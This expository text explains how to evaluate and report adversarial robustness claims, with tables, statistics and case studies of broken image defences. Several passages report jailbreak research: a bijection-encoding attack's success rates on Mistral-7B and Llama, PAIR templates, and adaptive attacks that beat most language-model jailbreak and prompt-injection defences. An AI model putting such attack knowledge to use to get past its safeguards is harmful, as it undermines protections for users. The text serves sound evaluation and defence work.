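### Requests, rivals and removed parts

Language-model evaluators have to describe their inputs in more detail than image researchers do, because a "harmful" request may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests from the large study of 17 jailbreaks. The requests were written to break major providers' usage policies, but some were ordinary questions, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven, and would clearly be fine in two. The jailbreak study had measured success rates of 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% on Vicuna 7B with one response to each unaltered request, but a high success rate on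 such a set is weak evidence about a model's safety.

For a defence that may refuse to classify suspicious inputs, Carlini and colleagues suggest a curve showing how much clean accuracy it loses as its refusal threshold gets stricter, because a single clean accuracy figure isn't enough. They also want authors to compare their defence with a rival's true results. If a rival defence was reported at 99% and a later attack brought it down to 80%, the table should give 80%.

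A complete ablation table reports accuracy under attack with each part of the defence removed separately, and with all the parts meant to provide security removed together. Suppose a defence resizes each image, removes noise from it and passes it to an adversarially trained network, and keeps 55% accuracy under attack. It keeps 54% without the noise removal, and 6% with an ordinary network in place of the trained one. The training therefore provides nearly all the robustness, and the paper would need to give a reason for keeping the noise removal. The evaluator then removes both the noise removal and the adversarial training, which leaves an ordinary network and the resizing, a step not meant to provide security. If that version still kept 30%, the attack would be failing for some reason unrelated to the defence. Each reduced version needs a fresh attack, because examples built against the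 full defence may not suit a simpler one.

If a defence has an adjustable strength, Carlini and colleagues advise showing that the model becomes vulnerable when the strength is set too low.

### A grid of three radii and three iteration counts

The numbers in this table are invented. They give robust accuracy on 1,000 images for a network with 84% clean accuracy, attacked by PGD with five restarts and a step size of ε/4.

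| Radius | 10 iterations | 100 iterations | 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 70% | 69% | 69% |
| 8/255 | 58% | **51%** | 50% |
| 16/255 | 45% | 24% | 12% |

A paper that reported only the bold cell would claim 51% accuracy at 8/255. Running ten times as many iterations breaks ten more images, so the claim is nearly right, but 50% is the better figure. At 4/255, even ten iterations are almost enough. At 16/255, accuracy halves between 100 and 1,000 iterations and may well fall further with more, so none of the three figures at that radius is reliable enough to quote.

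The columns show how the number of attack iterations changes the shape of the robustness curve. Between the smallest and largest radius, accuracy falls by 25 points with 10 iterations and by 57 points with 1,000, so the 10-iteration attack makes the defence appear to weaken gently.

The corner cells are informative because they combine extremes. The 12% at the bottom right shows that the attack can break most images given a large enough radius and enough time, so nothing blocks it completely. A hurried evaluation at the same radius would have found the bottom-left figure, which is 33 points higher.

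Varying one setting at a time from the bold cell would have filled in only the middle row and the middle column. From those five cells, a reader would expect the bottom right corner to be 51 − 27 − 1 = 23%, where 27 is the loss from the larger radius and 1 is the loss from the extra iterations. The grid has 12% there, because larger radii need longer searches. This is the main reason to run a grid for settings that are likely to interact, and to vary the others one at a time.

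Hyperparameters also interact in real grids, sometimes in odd ways. Maple and colleagues tested a bijection attack, in which the prompt contains worked examples of the encoding. When the encoding changed every letter, the attack succeeded on 17% of requests to Mistral-7B with one example and on none with two or more. The best of the 36 configurations on that model used one example, changed no letters, and succeeded on 81% of requests. The same configuration succeeded on 1% on Llama-3.1-8B, where two examples gave 17%. A researcher who tuned the attack on Mistral-7B and used the same setting on Llama would have made Llama look almost immune, though the 36 configurations together succeeded on 43% of requests.

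Maple and colleagues also end each row and column with the share of requests that at least one of its configurations broke, a practice worth copying. On Mistral-7B, the six configurations with one worked example together broke 96% of requests. The image grid above doesn't need this column, because a run of 1,000 iterations already includes the first 10 and 100.

### Counting each input once

Suppose we run two attacks on the same ten images, all of which the model classifies correctly beforehand. An × marks an image that the model misclassifies after the attack.

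| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | × | × | × | × | | | | | | | 60% |
| B | | | × | × | × | × | | | | | 60% |
| Either | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | | | 40% |

Each attack leaves 60%, but only four images survive both. An attacker with access to both attacks would use whichever works on the image at hand, so the robust accuracy is at most 40%. Let r(a, x) be 1 if input x survives attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. For N inputs, the figure that Carlini and colleagues ask for is

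per-input worst case = (1/N) Σₓ minₐ r(a, x),

which takes the minimum over attacks for each input and then averages over inputs. Reversing the order gives the strongest single attack,

minₐ (1/N) Σₓ r(a, x),

which is 60% here. The reversed version can never be lower than the per-input worst case, and a reader can't convert one into the other. Two rows of 60% are compatible with any worst case from 20%, if the attacks break entirely different images, to 60%, if they break the same ones.

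Averaging over attacks is worse still. Adding a third attack that breaks nothing raises the mean accuracy from 60% to 73%, although the model hasn't changed and its worst-case accuracy is still 40%. Reporting a single row avoids that problem but lets authors choose the row. It also encourages claims such as "our model is better against attack A and theirs is better against attack B", which Carlini and colleagues consider useless, particularly if one attack is much weaker than the other.

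They concede that the strongest attack often comes very close to the per-input worst case. The difference was 0.01 points for the network of Rice and colleagues, but Xia and colleagues found differences of about four points or more. Computing the worst case takes almost no extra computation, since the evaluator has already run the attacks.

The gap can be much larger for language models. With one round each, the three PAIR templates that Maple and colleagues compared succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests to Mistral-7B, and at least one template succeeded on 48%. As with the three-round results, the combined figure comes from three times as many responses. If the model or the judge is random, a single recorded success may be luck, so the evaluator should retest it with new samples.

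### Sample size and paired comparisons

For a rate p measured on n independent inputs, the usual 95% margin is

±1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Inputs | Margin at a rate of 50% | Margin at a rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 8 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 6 points |
| 200 | 7 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 2 points |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 0.6 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many inputs. An evaluation on 50 requests can distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 80%, but not 45% from 55%. The margin includes only the error from randomly sampling inputs, not the error from a weak attack or an inaccurate judge.

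The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. One success in 50 gives 2% ± 4 points, which extends below zero. The NeurIPS conference (2026) warns authors in its paper checklist against symmetric error bars that extend outside the possible range. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 0.4% to 10.5% for the same data.

Comparing two models on the same inputs can be much more precise than the separate margins suggest. Suppose model A survives on 520 of 1,000 images and model B on 500. Treated as independent samples, the difference is 2 ± 4.4 points, which is no evidence of anything. But the images on which both models survive, or both fail, tell us nothing about which is better. Let b be the number on which only A survives and c the number on which only B does. The difference is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

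√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If b = 40 and c = 20, the difference is 2.0 ± 1.5 points and A is probably better. If b = 140 and c = 120, the difference is 2.0 ± 3.2 points and it is unclear whether A is better. Both cases produce the same two entries in a results table, so authors should print b and c or release the outcomes so that readers can count them.

When the evaluator has a smallest breaking distance for each image, a paired test can also use the sizes of the differences. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test does this, and the 2023 *Reproducibility Checklist* for the AI conference AAAI lists it as an example of a suitable test.

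### Seeds

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. Training with different seeds produces different networks, so a claim about a training method needs the average and spread over several networks. Attack runs with different seeds are repeated attempts on the same network, much like restarts, so the evaluator should combine their results input by input for the robustness claim. The range across attack runs is still useful because it shows how much a single run would have missed.

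Suppose five networks trained by the same method have robust accuracies of 49%, 50%, 51%, 52% and 53%. An author could report the mean of 51% with ±1.6 (the standard deviation), ±0.7 (the standard error of the mean) or ±2.0 (a 95% interval, which uses a multiplier of 2.78 because there are only five values). NeurIPS asks authors to state which of these they are showing, how they calculated it, and which source of variation it covers. An error bar that covers five attack seeds on one network can be very short, but it doesn't show how much the accuracy would vary if the network were retrained.

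### Denominators

As with the network of Rice and colleagues, an attack success rate depends on whether it counts all inputs or only those the model classified correctly before the attack. The choice can also reverse a comparison. Suppose model A has 90% clean accuracy and 54% robust accuracy, and model B has 80% and 50%. Over all inputs, the error rate under attack is 46% for A and 50% for B, so A looks safer. Over correctly classified inputs, the success rate is (90 − 54)/90 = 40% for A and (80 − 50)/80 = 37.5% for B, so B looks safer. Both calculations are valid, and printing clean and robust accuracy side by side lets the reader do both.

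When authors compare several models only on images that all of them classify correctly, they should also report how many images remain. A weak model can shrink the set and leave mostly easy images.

### Choosing settings on the inputs used for the result

Selecting attack settings on the test inputs can be misleading, but it is harmless when the evaluator counts every successful attack on a fixed classifier. For example, if an evaluator tries 50 settings on an image classifier, the share of images classified correctly under all 50 is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy for those images.

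Choosing the best of several versions of a defence by their test scores also inflates its reported robust accuracy. Suppose 20 versions of a network, saved during training, each have a true robust accuracy of 50% and are tested on the same 1,000 images. If the measurement errors were independent, the best version would score about 53% by luck. Because the versions share test images, their errors are partly shared too, so the real bias is smaller, but it can still be comparable to the gap between adjacent entries on a leaderboard. Authors should choose the version using separate images and then evaluate it once on the test set, as they should when choosing the best of many jailbreak configurations.

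What to hold out depends on the claim. Scionis and colleagues wanted attack ensembles that would work on untested defences, so they held out whole defences. Holding out only images and keeping the same defences would not have tested this. The ensembles' average optimality on the 13 held-out defences was within 0.4 percentage points of their average on the 17 used for tuning, which is good evidence that the tuning carried over.

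### The 2019 checklist

Much of this advice comes from a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in February 2019. They meant it as a living document and invited other researchers to edit it. They added each item because it would have exposed the flaw in several failed evaluations they knew of.

The list has three tiers. The first covers common severe flaws that can invalidate a robustness claim, including a missing threat model, attacks that ignore how the defence works, and a missing curve of attack success against radius. The second covers pitfalls that don't apply to every defence, such as mishandled randomness or an attack that hasn't converged. The third covers special cases, including removing parts of the defence and taking the worst case across attacks for each input. The per-input worst case probably belongs in a higher tier, because it applies whenever an evaluator runs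 more than one attack.

The first item on the list is an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that some useless defences would pass every item, and point out that some of the strongest defences of the time, including that of Mądry and colleagues, did not. A reviewer who judges an evaluation by counting the items it satisfies is therefore misusing the list. If an item is missing, the reviewer should ask whether it matters for this defence. Completing the list is also no substitute for an attack designed to break the defence.

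### Short tables or full distributions

The checklist's preference for a short table of diverse attacks seems to conflict with later work. In 2026, Maple and colleagues asked for the success rate of every configuration an author tried, and Scionis and colleagues asked for whole curves under four norms.

The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because Carlini and colleagues also want authors to report every hyperparameter, explain how they chose it, and show the full curve of accuracy against radius. They object to rows that repeat the same evidence. Their example is PGD and an older attack that is nearly identical except for the random start.

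The remaining disagreement is about when two rows repeat each other. Similar names or similar totals don't show that they do. The three PAIR templates are variants of one attack with fairly similar success rates, yet together they broke twice as many requests as the best one did in a single round. As a practical rule, two variants can share a row if the worst case for both together is about the same as for the stronger one alone.

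A paper can put a short table in the main text, the full grid in an appendix, and the outcome for each input in a file, but this compromise works only under some conditions.

The appendix can't replace a file with a row for each input, attack, setting and seed. With that file, a reader can recompute the worst case, change the denominator or run a paired test. Maple and colleagues note that a reader can't recover combined coverage from a list of success rates, because the rates don't show which requests each variant broke. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because such detail was missing.

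The main table can't be too short either. NeurIPS tells authors to treat the appendix as optional reading for reviewers, and considers it inappropriate to put critical experiments there. Evidence that the attack converged is critical because the headline result depends on it. The main table for an image classifier should therefore have at least six rows: clean accuracy, the headline attack, the same attack with more iterations, the best attack of a different kind, the worst case across all attacks, and the result with the defence removed. The curve can go in a figure beside the table.

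File size is rarely an obstacle to sharing attack results. A thousand altered CIFAR-10 images take about 12 MB at four bytes per colour value, within the 100 MB that NeurIPS (2026) allows for supplementary material. A thousand ImageNet images at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels take about 600 MB, so they would need outside storage. The outcomes alone would easily fit within the limit for either dataset.

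Jailbreak records are harder to publish because working prompts and harmful answers can do damage. Authors can release the verdicts with an identifier for each request and share the text only with vetted people. Outsiders could then recompute success at a different K but couldn't check the judge's verdicts.

Code and models matter as much as the records. Carlini and colleagues ask for the exact model behind the published figures, because a retrained copy may behave differently, and for a one-line command that runs the whole defence on a given input. They report that the researchers who re-examined the defences from one 2018 conference spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them.

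### Staged evaluation

Running everything in the template on every candidate would take too much compute. Maple and colleagues reply that authors who report the best of many configurations have already run the others, so reporting them all adds little work. That is true for authors who searched, but those who used one default setting would have to run more tests.

Scionis and colleagues suggest a more general answer, which is to reject a candidate early if its curve after 4,000 passes per image is already below a rival's after 12,000. In their example, the candidate had 36.0% robust accuracy at radius 8/255 and the rival had 66.7%. Stopping there saved 8,000 passes per image, or 8 million over the 1,000 images. If the order is unclear, the evaluator continues the same run to 8,000 passes, compares again on the same images, and goes on to 12,000 only if necessary.

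The shortcut can only rule candidates out. A candidate whose curve is above the rival's after 4,000 passes may still fall below it, so showing that the candidate is better requires the full evaluation. If the attack is weak against the candidate, the only effect is that the candidate remains under consideration.

More passes don't always separate two defences. Two other CIFAR-10 defences had 67.9% and 67.8% at 8/255 after 4,000 passes, and the same figures after 12,000. They differ by one image in 1,000, so ranking them requires more images.

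Staging also reduces the computation the grid needs. With five restarts, the invented grid needs up to 30,000 passes per image, or 30 million for 1,000 images. Running the whole grid on 200 images and only the 8/255 row on the other 800 cuts the total to 14 million. The cells outside that row then have margins of error of up to 7 points, which are small enough to reveal the 33-point gap in the bottom row.

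For language models, sampling more responses per request can only raise the measured attack success rate on a fixed set of requests. An evaluator can therefore drop a defence that has failed on more requests after 10 responses than another has after 100, provided the judge is about equally accurate on both.

### What conferences require

NeurIPS rejects without review any paper that leaves out its checklist. Of the 16 questions, five bear directly on an ablation:

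- Does the paper give enough information to reproduce the main results?
- Are the code and data available, with the exact command to run them?
- Does it state the settings and how the authors chose them?
- Does it have error bars or similar, with an explanation of what they cover?
- Does it give the computing resources for each experiment? The guidance adds that authors should disclose whether failed or preliminary runs took more.

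Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and justify the answer in a sentence or two. A "no" with a good reason, such as the expense of repeated runs, is generally acceptable. In the main track, NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but doesn't require it. In the evaluations and datasets track, NeurIPS (2026) requires code when the main contribution is reusable software, such as a benchmarking platform. Authors may leave code out of an analytical paper if they explain why, and reviewers then decide whether they can assess the claims without it.

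Among other venues, ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for language-processing conferences, has authors complete a checklist on responsible research. IJCAI, a general AI conference, offers a reproducibility form but doesn't expect authors to submit it. AAAI's 2023 form comes closest to asking for an ablation, with a question on how many values the authors tried for each hyperparameter, over what range, and by what criterion they chose the final one.

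These are general forms for machine-learning research, and none of the NeurIPS questions is about whether an attack was strong enough. Researchers who tested a defence with only ten steps of PGD could truthfully answer yes to all five.

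## Judging a published robustness claim from its tables

A reviewer usually has only a few days and no code, so they can't run a stronger attack. But the paper's tables often contain enough information to show that an attack failed, or to narrow the claim to what the experiments support.

### The order of reading

1. Find the exact claim. Write it as one sentence with the norm, radius, dataset, attacker's knowledge and accuracy. The abstract often makes a wider claim than the experiments do.
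2. Find the strongest cell against it. This is the lowest accuracy anywhere in the paper, appendix included, under an attack that the threat model allows. Results at smaller radii count too, and so does clean accuracy, since an attacker may leave the image alone.
3. Check whether the table could have shown failure. Imagine that the defence is worthless and ask whether the same attack would still have produced these numbers. It helps if the attack breaks the undefended model, gets stronger with more steps, and brings accuracy down to chance at a large radius.
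4. List the missing cells. The reporting template supplies the candidates, and the reviewer should rank them by how far each could move the main result. A missing attack on the whole defence matters more than a missing seed.
5. Decide what can still be concluded. Rewrite the sentence from step 1 so that every part of it has a result behind it. Often that leaves a smaller claim that is still worth publishing.

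### Sabre: what the paper showed and what needed the code

IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference, accepted a defence called Sabre for its 2024 meeting. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) explains for general readers what was wrong with it, and *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) gives the technical account. Carlini is also the first author of the 2019 checklist.

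| Fault | Where a reader could find it |
|---|---|
| Over 60% accuracy on MNIST at ℓ∞ radius 0.5 | The published accuracy curve |
| 94% accuracy under attack, 83% without one | The published results |
| Higher accuracy after 100 iterations of PGD than after a single step | The published results |
| About 30% accuracy for a known baseline that scores over 90% | The published results, compared with earlier papers |
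| No attack designed for Sabre | The description of the experiments |
| A bug in the attack's gradient | The code |
| Defence components that the paper does not describe | The code and letters from the authors |

The first fault is enough to reject the evaluation, because the plain grey square holds any ten-class model to about 10% at that radius.

The second shows that the attack did worse than doing nothing. The Sabre team replied that their defence removes noise from its inputs, which raises accuracy. Carlini answers that if that were the reason, leaving the image unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones they used.

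The third is a standard sign of gradient masking, since 99 more attack steps should not make a defense look more robust. The fourth is harder to catch, because only someone who knows the earlier result would notice that the baseline is too low. The low baseline also made Sabre's advantage look much larger than it was.

A careful reader could therefore have worked out, without running any code, that accuracy at radius 0.5 is at most about 10% and that the figure reported as 94% is at most 83%. The reader could also have dismissed the rest of the curve as unreliable, but could not have told from the tables whether Sabre was worthless or was a good defence that had been tested incorrectly.

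The flaw in Sabre's evaluation was in its code. Sabre transforms each image before classifying it, and the evaluation used the identity approximation (BPDA) to pass gradients back through the transformation. The approximation was unnecessary and weakened the attack. Carlini removed it by editing one line, and accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

The authors then said that their first code release had been incomplete and supplied a new version, with a rounding step that was not in the paper. Rounding blocks the gradient, so this time the attack needed the approximation, but the new code left it out. Carlini added the approximation, again by changing one line, and broke the defence a second time. A third version came weeks later with about 300 lines of changes, and commenting out one line was enough to break it too.

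Sabre's authors argued that the added component was not fundamental and that a conference paper had no room for it. Carlini seems right to object that the paper should have described the component if Sabre needs it, and that otherwise the published version should have withstood attack without it.

Running the attack with and without the gradient approximation would probably have exposed the first two bugs and would have added one row to the table.

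Carlini also describes another defence, which the conference that accepted Sabre accepted in 2023. A figure in that paper shows about 30% attack success at an ℓ∞ radius of 2.5, on images whose colour values run from 0 to 1. An attacker can already swap any image for any other at a radius of 1, so the range of the axis is enough to show that something went wrong.

### Thirteen defences whose authors had mostly tried adaptive attacks

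A missing adaptive attack is easier to spot than a weak one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the papers included an adaptive attack, compared with hardly any in 2017 and about a third in 2018, but all thirteen defences still did substantially worse than claimed. Researchers behind twelve of them replied and confirmed the results.

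Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that each illustrated a different idea, so their 13 out of 13 failures don't give a failure rate for the whole field. But they chose the defences before knowing the outcome, and they published every case.

The table gives five of the defences, with accuracy under the original attack and under the new one.

| Defence | Original | New | Main problem with the original attack |
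|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | 50.0% | 0.16% | It followed the gradient of a function full of jumps |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% | It took ten short steps |
| Error Correcting Codes | 57% | 5% | It took no account of the defence |
| Mixup Inference | 57% | 43.9% | It averaged finished examples instead of gradients |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | 30% | 11% | It tried to fool every detector at once |

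Ensemble Diversity is the clearest case of a defence tested with untuned attacks. Ensemble Diversity used several attacks, all closely related to PGD, with ten steps of ε/10, too few to cross the allowed range. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and three repeats lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, developed after the defence was published, succeeded on the remaining images.

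Other attacks optimised the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and they found many evaluations that used an inconsistent loss. One defence trained its network to place each image near a target point for the image's class, but its original evaluation used ordinary cross-entropy as the attack loss. When Tramèr and colleagues used the distance to those points as the loss, accuracy fell below 0.5% at radius 0.031.

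Some attacks also left out part of the defence, often its randomness. ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its original evaluation approximated the gradient of the reconstruction but did not average over the random choices. Averaging over them reduced accuracy to 15% at radius 8/255. The ME-Net paper also combined the defence with adversarial training, but the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone, presumably because the network was trained on examples from the weak attack.

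Overly complex attacks were a common problem. One paper's attack used a loss with four weighted parts, two of which had no usable gradients. Another paper's attack targeted every component of a system, though only one of the four loss terms had much influence on the result. The new attacks were simpler than the originals in every case. Many authors had also reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to their own.

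How many of these problems could a reader have caught without the code? Going by the descriptions that Tramèr and colleagues give, at least seven of the thirteen papers contained a warning:

- Three had no adaptive attack. One of these, Error Correcting Codes, also reported nearly 40% accuracy at radius 0.5, the same kind of impossible figure as Sabre's.
- Ensemble Diversity used ten steps of ε/10.
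- In two papers, the attack kept failing when the allowed change was very large or unlimited.
- In the Mixup Inference paper, the adaptive attack did no better than the ordinary ones.

The tables in "Asymmetrical Adversarial Training" gave no sign that the paper's attack was too weak, so a reader could have found the weakness only by thinking of a better attack. The design was simple, gradient masking was unlikely, and attacking the classifier and all its detectors together seemed natural. Tramèr and colleagues found a stronger attack that targets one class at a time and fools only the detector for that class.

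### Reading a 2026 appendix: ZePAD

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) presents a defence called ZePAD. Many developers build classifiers on public pretrained encoders, so an attacker can download the same encoder and craft input changes that disrupt any classifier built on it, without knowing what that classifier does. In ZePAD, the defender fine-tunes two public encoders on adversarial examples and trains a third on ordinary images. The system averages their predictions, giving more weight to whichever encoder is more confident.

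The abstract claims a gain of 73.86% in robustness "in certain cases". This figure comes from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where average accuracy under attack over 11 encoders rose from 13.11% to 86.97%. The attack was AdvEncoder, an existing method, with perturbations limited to 10/255, and the attacker knew about one of the two public encoders. The problem statement doesn't fix the norm, though 10/255 suggests ℓ∞. So the claim applies to existing attacks by someone with partial knowledge.

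The result that most weakens the robustness claim is in the appendix, where Lei and colleagues test what they call a white-box attacker, who has access to both public encoders. Their discussion highlights average accuracies of 89.10% on SVHN and 86.80% on a set of animal photographs. On a 20-class subset of ImageNet, the average was 52.35%, and for one pair of encoders accuracy was 30.75%, compared with 68.65% on clean images. That is still much better than the 6.15% without the defence.

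The appendix also has a table of larger radii for CIFAR-10. These are two of its five encoders, with the average of all five.

| Radius | BYOL | ReSSL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | 80.18% | 84.58% | 79.46% |
| 12/255 | 74.29% | 72.41% | 70.21% |
| 14/255 | 57.67% | 66.41% | 63.82% |
| 16/255 | 53.49% | 66.53% | 57.75% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that accuracy stays above 50% when the radius grows by 60%, which is true for this attack. But the table stops before accuracy falls to chance. At the rate of decline between the last two rows, that would happen at about 32/255, so a few more rows would probably have shown it. The table also has no radius between 0 and 10/255, and no column for an undefended encoder or a rival defence.

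ReSSL's accuracy rises by 0.12 points in the last row. It should never rise, but 0.12 points is only about 12 images in 10,000. BYOL's uneven losses of 6, 17 and then 4 points are more informative, because they vary far more than sampling error would explain. AdvEncoder must be trained before it can attack, so its strength may have varied between training runs. Several training runs at each radius, with the lowest accuracy reported, would show whether it did.

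The attack does work on undefended encoders. At 10/255 it reduces the same five to an average accuracy of about 20%, so ZePAD clearly obstructs it.

More importantly, Lei and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to ZePAD. They use five existing attacks, and their white-box experiments give the attacker more encoders but keep the same methods. None of these attacks targets the combined prediction. A white-box attacker in the usual sense, which the paper's appendix also gives, would also have the third encoder, the classification layers and the weighting rule.

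The white-box attack seems to have made little use of its extra knowledge. Two pairs of encoders appear in both the main and the white-box experiments, on six datasets each. In eight of these twelve comparisons, accuracy was higher against the better-informed attacker, even though that attacker could have ignored the second encoder. Clean accuracy differs by up to five points between the two sets of experiments, so the networks are probably not identical, and that may explain some of the reversals. But it can't easily explain one reversal on SVHN, where accuracy under attack was 10 points higher and clean accuracy was almost the same.

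The component ablation supports the same conclusion. On the animal photographs, one undefended encoder scored 35.46% under attack and the full system scored 74.71%. The three-encoder system scored 59.40% without any adversarial fine-tuning, so about 60% of the gain came from combining ordinary networks. Lei and colleagues take this as evidence that the encoders have complementary strengths. But we would expect the same result if an attack built on one encoder transferred poorly to the other two. An attack built on all three would distinguish between these explanations.

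The comparison with rival defences also needs care. On STL-10, a ten-class photograph dataset, TRADES had 50.50% clean accuracy with one encoder and between 50.60% and 52.60% under the five attacks, so the attacks evidently did not reduce its accuracy. With the other encoder, ZePAD fell from 82.07% to 73.26% under AdvEncoder, while TRADES fell from 50.79% to 50.66%. ZePAD's lead in this comparison therefore comes from its much higher clean accuracy. Another rival, PGD-based adversarial training, had only 13.72% clean accuracy with one encoder, which is close to guessing, so a reviewer should ask whether it was trained properly.

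The most important result missing from the tables is a gradient attack on the whole system. ZePAD's output is a weighted average of probabilities, so an attacker with full access could follow its gradient directly. Tramèr and colleagues broke another three-network defence in much the same way, by averaging its networks' probabilities and running 100 iterations of PGD. It would be unfair to reject the paper for omitting this attack, because an attacker with full access is outside ZePAD's main threat model. But an attacker within the threat model could train a substitute for the private encoder and attack all three networks together.

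The results still support the smaller but useful claim that, at 10/255, ZePAD makes classifiers much harder to fool with existing attacks built on the public encoders. The paper should either drop the word "white-box" or change its experiments. Lei and colleagues deserve credit for testing 11 encoders on six datasets and publishing the unflattering results along with the good ones, which lets readers work all this out.

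### A complete table of the wrong attack

Fuller tables help most by exposing untuned attacks and making selective reporting harder. For example, a row with more attack steps would have shown a figure other than 48% for Ensemble Diversity. Sabre reported figures that contradicted its claim, and without its result at radius 0.5 and its clean accuracy, readers would have had much less evidence for judging that claim.

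Adding rows to a table doesn't help if every row has the same fault. If Lei and colleagues ran AdvEncoder at 20 radii with ten seeds each, their table would still contain no attack on the combined system. Sabre's attacks used the same buggy code, so a finer grid of radii and step sizes would have repeated the error in every cell.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. They therefore want authors to treat earlier attacks as a basic check and spend most of their effort on new ones aimed at the defence's weakest part. They also doubt that any automated tool can do this. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and on two of those it only partly succeeded, while their own attacks broke the defence completely. The automated search by Yao and colleagues has since narrowed that gap,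 but only for the kinds of attack it includes.

The same problem affects language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions hidden in outside content. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Many of the original evaluations used a fixed set of known attack texts. A table of results on such a set gives very little evidence about an attacker who reacts to the defence, even if it lists every text, model and seed.

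### Independent re-evaluation

One reply is that reviewers should rely less on tables and more on outsiders who try to break the defence. The record supports this, since outsiders found the bug in Sabre, the better attack on Asymmetrical Adversarial Training and the failures of the language-model defences, all of which the defences' developers had missed. Outsiders also have no reason to stop when the numbers look good. Tramèr and colleagues released their code to encourage more such work, and *The Attacker Moves Second* urges authors to make their defences easy for other people to query and attack.

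Re-evaluation is probably the stronger safeguard, but it is slow and rare. Carlini has broken more than 30 published defences and complains that so few others try, although hundreds could. The re-evaluation of Sabre also depended on the authors' cooperation, and six emails over six weeks did not obtain the code for the third version.

Re-evaluations can also be wrong. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) reports that a well-known 2018 study tested one defence using a faulty re-implementation that weakened it. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes a mistake in the attack code, which was supposed to keep changes within 8/255 but allowed some as large as 160/255. With the limit enforced, the defence kept some of its robustness.

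Good tables make re-evaluation faster and easier to check. An outsider can use them to decide where to start. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, were confident of an error in one speech-recognition defence because the paper's own attack fell short of 100% success with no limit on the change. Reviewers can also use tables to reject a paper like Sabre before publication, when nobody has had time to study the code. Re-evaluations need the same scrutiny. In one, a row giving the largest change in any altered image would have shown 160/255 where the limit was 8/255.
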